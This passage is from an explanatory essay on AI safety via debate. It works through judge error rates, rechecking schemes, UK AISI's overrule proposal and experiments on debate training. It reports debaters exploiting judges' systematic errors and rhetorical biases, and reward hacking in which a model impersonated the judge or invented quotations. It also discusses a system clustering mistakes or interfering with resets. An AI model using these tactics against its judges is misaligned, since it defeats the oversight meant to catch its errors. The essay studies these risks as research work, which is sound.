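Misses only lengthen the search. A judge who overlooks 20% of false final claims catches a lie in 0.8/64 = 1/80 of runs instead of 1/64, so reaching 95% takes about 238 runs instead of 190. Even a judge who overlooks half of them needs only about 380 runs. (This would not be true of a systematic error, because a judge who always accepts the same false claim will still accept it on the thousandth run.)

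False alarms are far more harmful if Alice loses the whole debate after a single conviction, meaning a verdict that her final claim is false. An honest Alice then has to avoid conviction in every run. With a false alarm rate of 1%, her chance of doing so over 190 judged runs is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of levels when ρ is 4.

| Levels | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for about 95% | Honest Alice survives, 1% false alarms | Honest Alice survives, 10% false alarms |
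|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 46 | 63% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 190 | 15% | Practically never |
| 4 | 1/256 | 765 | 0.05% | Practically never |

For an honest Alice to have a 95% chance of getting through all 190 runs, the false alarm rate could be no higher than about one in 3,700, or just under 0.03%. Even 1% is optimistic compared with the working range of 10% to 30%.

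The rule is also odd for an argument that rests on many papers. Alice's claim would still be true if 14 of the 60 papers did not support it, but she loses if the judge rejects even one. An honest mistake about one paper can therefore lose her the debate, just as a false alarm by the judge can.

Counting convictions over many runs would be fairer than acting on the first one. Suppose the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 10%. With one level, an honest Alice is convicted in 10% of runs and a lying one in at least 30%, so it takes about 40 runs to tell them apart with 95% reliability in both directions. With three levels, the rates are 10% and 11.25%, and it takes about 6,600 runs. The rates are so close because few of a lying Alice's runs end on a false claim, so most of her convictions are false alarms from runs that end on a true one.

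The same conflict arises in Zhang and colleagues' model of a person checking a single AI system, where one failed check is enough to reject a claim. Let c be the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, and q the probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. A false claim then passes n checks with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ, but a true claim is guaranteed to pass only with probability cⁿ, even if the AI system always answers well. In one of their examples, q is 20%, and c starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check. With 2 to 11 checks, the probability of accepting a false claim is then below 10% and the probability of rejecting a true one is below 20%.

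If c were 80%, matching a judge who is wrong 20% of the time, no number of checks would be guaranteed to meet both targets. Three checks would be enough to stop false claims, but the guarantee for a true claim would drop to 51%.

### Who answers the 190 questions

The human time needed depends on whether a person judges all 190 runs or leaves most of the work to the debaters. In Li and colleagues' protocol as written, a human judge evaluates the final claim in every run. At ten minutes per verdict, 190 runs would take almost 32 hours for one question.

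But their model doesn't require this division of labour. The debaters can consult human judgement too, and the proof of the lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, so it limits their combined number of questions regardless of which of them asks. In the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, the debaters only predict what a person would say. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) make this explicit in the conference version, where only the verifier's questions go to actual people.

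Bob could therefore go through the 190 runs alone, predict the human verdict in each, and bring the judge only a final claim that he expects to be found false. An honest Alice would face one judgement instead of 190. She would pass it 99% of the time if the false alarm rate were 1%, and 80% of the time if it were 20%. A panel of 13 independent judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would be wrong on that judgement about 1% of the time.

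This adaptation of the protocol is not part of the theorem, and it has two weaknesses. Bob has to predict well enough to recognize a false claim when he reaches one. He also chooses which claim the judge sees, and a dishonest Bob would choose one the judge is likely to get wrong.

Li and colleagues mention cross-examination of the whole tree as another way to need only one human answer. Alice would write out every subclaim at every level, and Bob would name a false one at the bottom. If each claim has 90 subclaims, three levels would produce 729,000 final claims, which an AI system might manage, but six would produce more than 500 billion.

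Training doesn't require settling each question with 95% certainty. The debaters could hold each debate once, and a verdict against Alice would reduce her reward instead of deciding whether her answer is right. With error rates of 10% and three levels, Alice would still do better by being honest, since she would lose 10% of debates when honest and at least 11.25% when lying. But the difference is small, and it could disappear if judges were slightly more likely to reject honest arguments than dishonest ones.

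### Rechecking each conviction

If people do judge every run, the protection for an honest Alice that takes the least work is to recheck only the convictions and count them only if other judges confirm them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a second independent judge reduces false convictions to 0.01 × 0.01, or one run in 10,000. Alice's chance of avoiding a false conviction across all the runs then rises from 15% to 98%.

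Less accurate judges need a larger panel for the recheck. The table assumes equal miss and false alarm rates, and enough runs to catch a lie with 95% probability. The last column gives the average number of verdicts when Alice is honest.

| Error rate of one judge | Who rechecks a conviction | Runs | Honest Alice survives | Human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One more judge | 194 | 98% | About 200 |
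| 10% | Majority of 11 | 212 | 99% | About 450 |
| 20% | Majority of 21 | 238 | 95% | About 1,240 |

Rechecking requires far fewer verdicts than counting convictions, which would require about 6,600 with an error rate of 10%. It also adds few misses, because a large panel seldom overturns a correct conviction. With an error rate of 20%, though, the 1,240 verdicts would still take more than 200 hours at ten minutes each.

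All of these figures depend on the second group of judges making different mistakes from the first. Suppose nearly everyone wrongly rejects a true claim on a small share of the final questions. If that share is 0.1%, an honest Alice has a 17% chance of facing such a question at least once in 190 runs, and the panel then confirms the wrong conviction. If the share is 1%, her chance of avoiding a wrong conviction in all 190 runs is back to 15%, no matter how many judges recheck the verdict.

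## Judge errors that a debater can seek out

A few final questions that nearly everyone gets wrong are a danger even if debates reach them only by chance. A debater that has learned which questions these are can steer debates to them much more often.

Suppose human judges always get 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet wrong and get the rest right. If debates ended on the same mix of questions, 1% of their verdicts would be wrong. But if a debater learns to end 30% of its debates on questions from that 1%, the judges will be wrong in 30% of debates, even though their judgement is no worse than before.

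The increase depends on how much more common the difficult questions become. If no question is more than κ times as common in debates as in ordinary life, an ordinary error rate of e can rise to at most κe. In this example κ is 30, so people would have to misjudge fewer than one ordinary question in 300 to keep the error rate in debates below 10%.

Either side can use a judge's mistaken belief. If the judge thinks every fourth year is a leap year, the bank's first system can submit a function that gives February 2100 a 29th day, and the judge will miss the bug. If the function correctly returns 28, the second system can cause a false alarm by claiming that it should return 29. An honest opponent can probably correct this belief easily by explaining the rule about centuries, so it is less dangerous than a mistake that persists after the honest side's best reply.

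A debater can learn to seek out judge errors without intending to, because training strengthens whatever wins, and arguments that end on questions the judge gets wrong win more often. If each round of training doubled the odds that a debate ends on such a question, the share of debates that do would rise from 1% to 24% after five rounds and 39% after six.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

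In its 2025 post on systematic errors, UK AISI proposed a way for the honest side to get around the judge's mistakes. As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob can then overrule the judge on up to the same fraction of questions.

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks the questions on which he wants to overrule the judge.
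2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. When the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and her argument works only because people misjudge certain questions. Those questions make up at most ε of the total, so Bob can mark them all and put in the right answers, and her argument fails. If her claim is true, Bob can instead replace right answers with wrong ones, so she needs an argument that still works with those wrong answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

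In the earlier example, 60 of 90 papers support a majority claim. Let μ be a random draw from the 90. If ε is 10%, Bob can overrule the judge on 9 papers, which leaves Alice with 51, still a majority. If ε is 20%, he can overrule the judge on 18, which leaves her with 42, so she loses even though her claim is true.

The judge's own mistakes also count against Alice. If people wrongly reject 9 of the supporting papers and Bob overrules the judge on 9 others, Alice again has only 42. To be sure of winning with a true claim, she therefore needs an argument that can withstand an error rate of 2ε.

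So the rule prevents misses but also rejects some true claims. This is a serious drawback for claims that depend on every part being right, such as the claim that the bank's program is correct. If μ is a random draw from the program's 1,250 eight-line pieces, Bob needs to overrule the judge on only one of them (0.08%) to win every time.

Bob can't write out R in full because it has to cover every question that might come up, so UK AISI suggests using a frozen copy of him, called Cliff. When the debate reaches a question for the judge, the debaters ask Cliff whether to mark it. They reset him each time so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. To check that he stays within the limit, they draw questions from μ and count how many he marks, which requires no human answers. About 1,600 draws would be enough to distinguish a Cliff who marks 2% of questions from one who marks the permitted 1%,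 with 95% reliability in both directions.

The difficulty is that Cliff must work out in advance where people go wrong. It might be possible to build him up gradually during the debate, but UK AISI doesn't yet know how, partly because different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions. Limited computing power also weakens the guarantee, because Bob can then correct only errors whose pattern he can describe efficiently.

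### Ordinary questions and the ones that debates produce

How well the rule works depends on whether μ describes ordinary questions or the ones that debates produce.

With ordinary questions, Bob may have far too much power, because the debaters' questions could all fall within the small region that UK AISI warns about. He could correct the judge's mistakes there, but he could also overrule every correct answer, so Alice would lose even if her claim were true.

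The mix of questions that debates produce is easy to observe, because the transcripts contain the questions. An organization could take a random sample of final questions and have a more careful team judge them again. If the team found no mistakes by the original judges in 300 questions, the judges' error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This result would apply only to the debaters that produced the sample. After more training they may ask different questions, and the team would have to check a new sample.

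The error rate on these questions may also be too high for the rule to be useful. If debaters have already steered 30% of final questions to points that people judge wrongly, ε has to be at least 30%. Bob could then overrule the judge on 27 of the 90 papers, which would be enough to overturn Alice's majority of 60.

### Objections to the proposal

One reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally, since many of the questions have no known correct answers to check people's answers against.

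The reply suggested two approaches. For some questions, a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary verdicts gives some idea of ε. The comparison requires knowing μ, which the reply conceded is hard, and it can't detect mistakes that the team shares with the judge.

In the other approach, developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little. The reply called this option not "amazing", which seems fair, because the resulting value doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If debates stop being useful when ε exceeds 1%, but people are wrong on 5% of the questions, Bob can correct at most a fifth of the mistakes.

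Another objection was that Bob could overrule the judge on exactly the questions that matter. Suppose the human judge is replaced with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. Questions related to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle on every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The same would happen in the debate about 90 papers if μ covered a million papers, since an ε of 0.1% would let Bob overrule the judge on 1,000 of them.

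This objection assumes that Bob chooses R after hearing the claim, and in the version with Cliff he does. One possible repair is to make Bob choose a single R for all debates beforehand. In UK AISI's model, people's answers depend only on the question in front of them, so a fixed R could still cover their mistakes. Bob could no longer tailor R to the claim being debated. But he would have to know people's weak spots even further in advance, and knowing them in advance was already the main difficulty with Cliff.

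### Rhetoric that moves human judges

The proposal treats the judge's mistakes as fixed, but a debater may be able to cause mistakes by how it argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people.

The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read. In most debates, either the correct or the incorrect side used a rhetorical technique designed to exploit a bias. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

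The techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift toward that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged earlier information to exploit the pull of first impressions | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
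| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms that added nothing | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the four estimates are too similar to show which works best. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because a judge can fairly consider an extra reason.

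The 8.6-point effect compares one side using a technique with neither side using one. In the study, 67% of participants chose the first speaker when that speaker used a technique, and 50% chose the first speaker when the second speaker used one. The effect of one side using a technique is about half of this 17-point difference.

If only the dishonest side used such techniques, and they changed the odds by the same factor, a judge who is normally wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 26% of the time. If both sides used them, the effects might largely cancel, but training would still reward both for rhetoric, and the verdict would depend less on who was right.

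Six AI models judged each debate first, and Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, regenerating the others until they passed. Untested manipulation would probably affect people less. But a debater in training also keeps what works, and it can try far more arguments against the judge it actually faces, so a trained debater might do better than 8.6 points.

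The experiment also put the other side at an unusual disadvantage. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments, so its opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. Only 30% of participants later identified the manipulated side, and 11% the technique. Pointing out the trick might have helped, since the 88 participants who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

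Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The gap may be due to the first two stories being easier to judge rather than to speaking order.

On average, the judges did little better than guessing, so they may have been easier to sway than judges who can check what they hear. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The bank's judge has better evidence, because running the function shows what it returns for 2100 regardless of how either side describes it.

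### What debaters learn from the judge they train against

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. An AI system can also learn tricks during training that nobody asked for. This is called reward hacking, and it means the system earns a high reward without doing the task well.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much an opponent helps. They trained a model on competition mathematics problems by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker AI model as the judge whose verdicts set the reward. In one version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique by Bob, whose reward rose as Alice's fell. The trained model played both Alice and Bob, and the judge never changed. The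 researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to impersonate the judge in comments within her solutions, and about 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

With Bob, the link between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for right answers. The gain of about two points from adding Bob is small, but it matters more that her accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

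This worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew very long and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

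Even with the limit, Bob learned to quibble about the wording of problems. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but later he rarely conceded, since conceding earned him nothing.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy came close to what it had been when the judge could reason and she couldn't reply. But her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations, so the extra round improved the verdicts more than the quality of the debate.

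In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. This is some evidence against the hope that honest arguments have a natural advantage.

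Other groups have had less success at preventing exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which Alice's answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They note that the problems in that experiment were easier and that the model could already solve most of them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI agents in a version of prover–estimator debate on questions about long texts. The agents ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving uninformative answers.

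Without a critic, Alice benefits from the judge's misses, but adding Bob as a critic gives him a reason to cause false alarms. These may do less damage in training than in a single decision. Suppose Bob can get the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Alice still wins four times as often when she is right, so training still pushes her toward right answers. But a bank that relied on this judge would reject 80% of correct programs.

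The judges in these training experiments were AI models, whose weaknesses may differ from people's. Even training on human verdicts would probably rely on a model that predicts them. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI therefore requires that people not be systematically wrong too often and that the model not differ systematically from people too often. If people are wrong on 1% of questions and the model differs from them on another 2%, debaters could exploit errors on up to 3% of questions.

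### Juries with different weaknesses

It is harder for a debater to exploit several judges at once if the judges have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report a June 2026 argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues call this judge hacking and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on a particular 1% of questions, and the judges' errors overlap only by chance. A jury that decides by majority vote is then wrong on about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%, of questions. A debater that can make any question 30 times as common would raise the jury's error rate to about 0.9%, compared with 30% for a single judge. But if all three judges share a false belief that affects 0.5% of questions, the debater can still raise the jury's error rate to 15%. A debater with no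 limit on how common it can make a question could also learn to target the 0.03% of questions where the judges' errors overlap by chance.

Carro and colleagues tested diversity among AI judges by instructing some to hold a true general belief about a topic and others a false one. The judges discussed each debate before giving a final verdict.

| Panel of seven | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
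|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Different models with different personas | 58.3% | 64.3% |

In the panels of identical models, judges tended to give in to the majority. Those in the minority who held the true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the true one only 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

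We can't tell whether the different models or the different personas made discussion useful, since the diverse panels had both. The false beliefs were given as instructions, which an AI model may follow differently from the way a person holds a conviction. The researchers also assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the debaters could not look for questions that the whole panel would get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average performance, whereas Voudouris and others consider the worst questions a debater can reach crucial.

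Drawing each jury at random from a varied pool seems sensible, because a debater that doesn't know who will judge can exploit differences between judges only to a limited extent. Random selection wouldn't help with beliefs that most of the pool shares. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error. Otherwise very different people are likely to share many of these.

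### Many small decisions and one irreversible one

How much error is acceptable depends on the harm a wrong verdict can cause. UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. It continues to train the system through debate for as long as the system is in use.

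The sketch has to support four claims.

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
- The error rate stays below ε while the company uses the system.
- The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

The last claim is true only in a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. To be cautious, UK AISI assumes that every mistake has the worst possible effect, as if the system were deliberately saving its mistakes for when the judge couldn't catch them. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome.

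If the system takes 100 actions per run and 1% of them are bad, a run contains one bad action on average. The table shows how often a run would then contain at least Z bad actions.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | If errors are independent | If errors cluster as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% of runs | Every run |
| 3 | 8% of runs | 33% of runs |
| 10 | About one run in 13 million | 10% of runs |

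The last column shows what the average does not rule out. An average of one bad action per run could mean ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. Independent mistakes would hardly ever produce ten in one run, but a system that knows where its judge is weak could group them deliberately. A low ε is therefore not enough without some limit on coordination. UK AISI relies on the resets to provide that limit, and warns that the system might interfere with them or that mistakes in separate runs could still add up.

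As a further check, the company debates the finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently let a false paper through 20% of the time, all five of five debates would let it through 0.03% of the time. If each debate also wrongly rejected a sound paper 10% of the time, this check would reject 41% of sound papers. But a paper with a flaw that the judge always accepts would pass all five debates.

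In low-stakes work, mistakes are tolerable because there is time to correct them. Suppose an AI system at the bank decides on 10,000 refunds a day of at most $50 each, and 1% of its decisions are wrong. The bank loses at most $5,000 a day, and further training can reduce the error rate if somebody notices the mistakes. Even if the system began getting every decision wrong, the bank would lose at most $500,000 a day until it intervened.

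Neither protection works when a single irreversible decision can cause a disaster. Z is then 1, and later training comes too late. A low average error rate is also weak evidence about the one decision that matters. A system that deceives its judge once in 10,000 decisions has an error rate of only 0.01%, but that one decision could be whether to give the system control of something the company can't take back. UK AISI accepts that its argument fails in high-stakes settings, where it would need separate evidence that the system doesn't behave well only during training.

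It offers two tentative ideas for extending the argument. One is to debate many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, so that training can correct some mistakes before they do harm. The other is a hope that people are less likely to be wrong about the most serious mistakes. That may be true of accidental mistakes, which tend to be more obvious when they are large, but it is less convincing when a debater is looking for a serious mistake that the judge will accept.

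Sometimes the easiest solution is to make the decision reversible. The bank could run the new loan program alongside the old one for a few months and compare their repayment schedules before using the new one to charge customers. If the judge had wrongly accepted the February function, the schedules would differ for loans that run past February 2100, provided the old program has the leap-year rule right.
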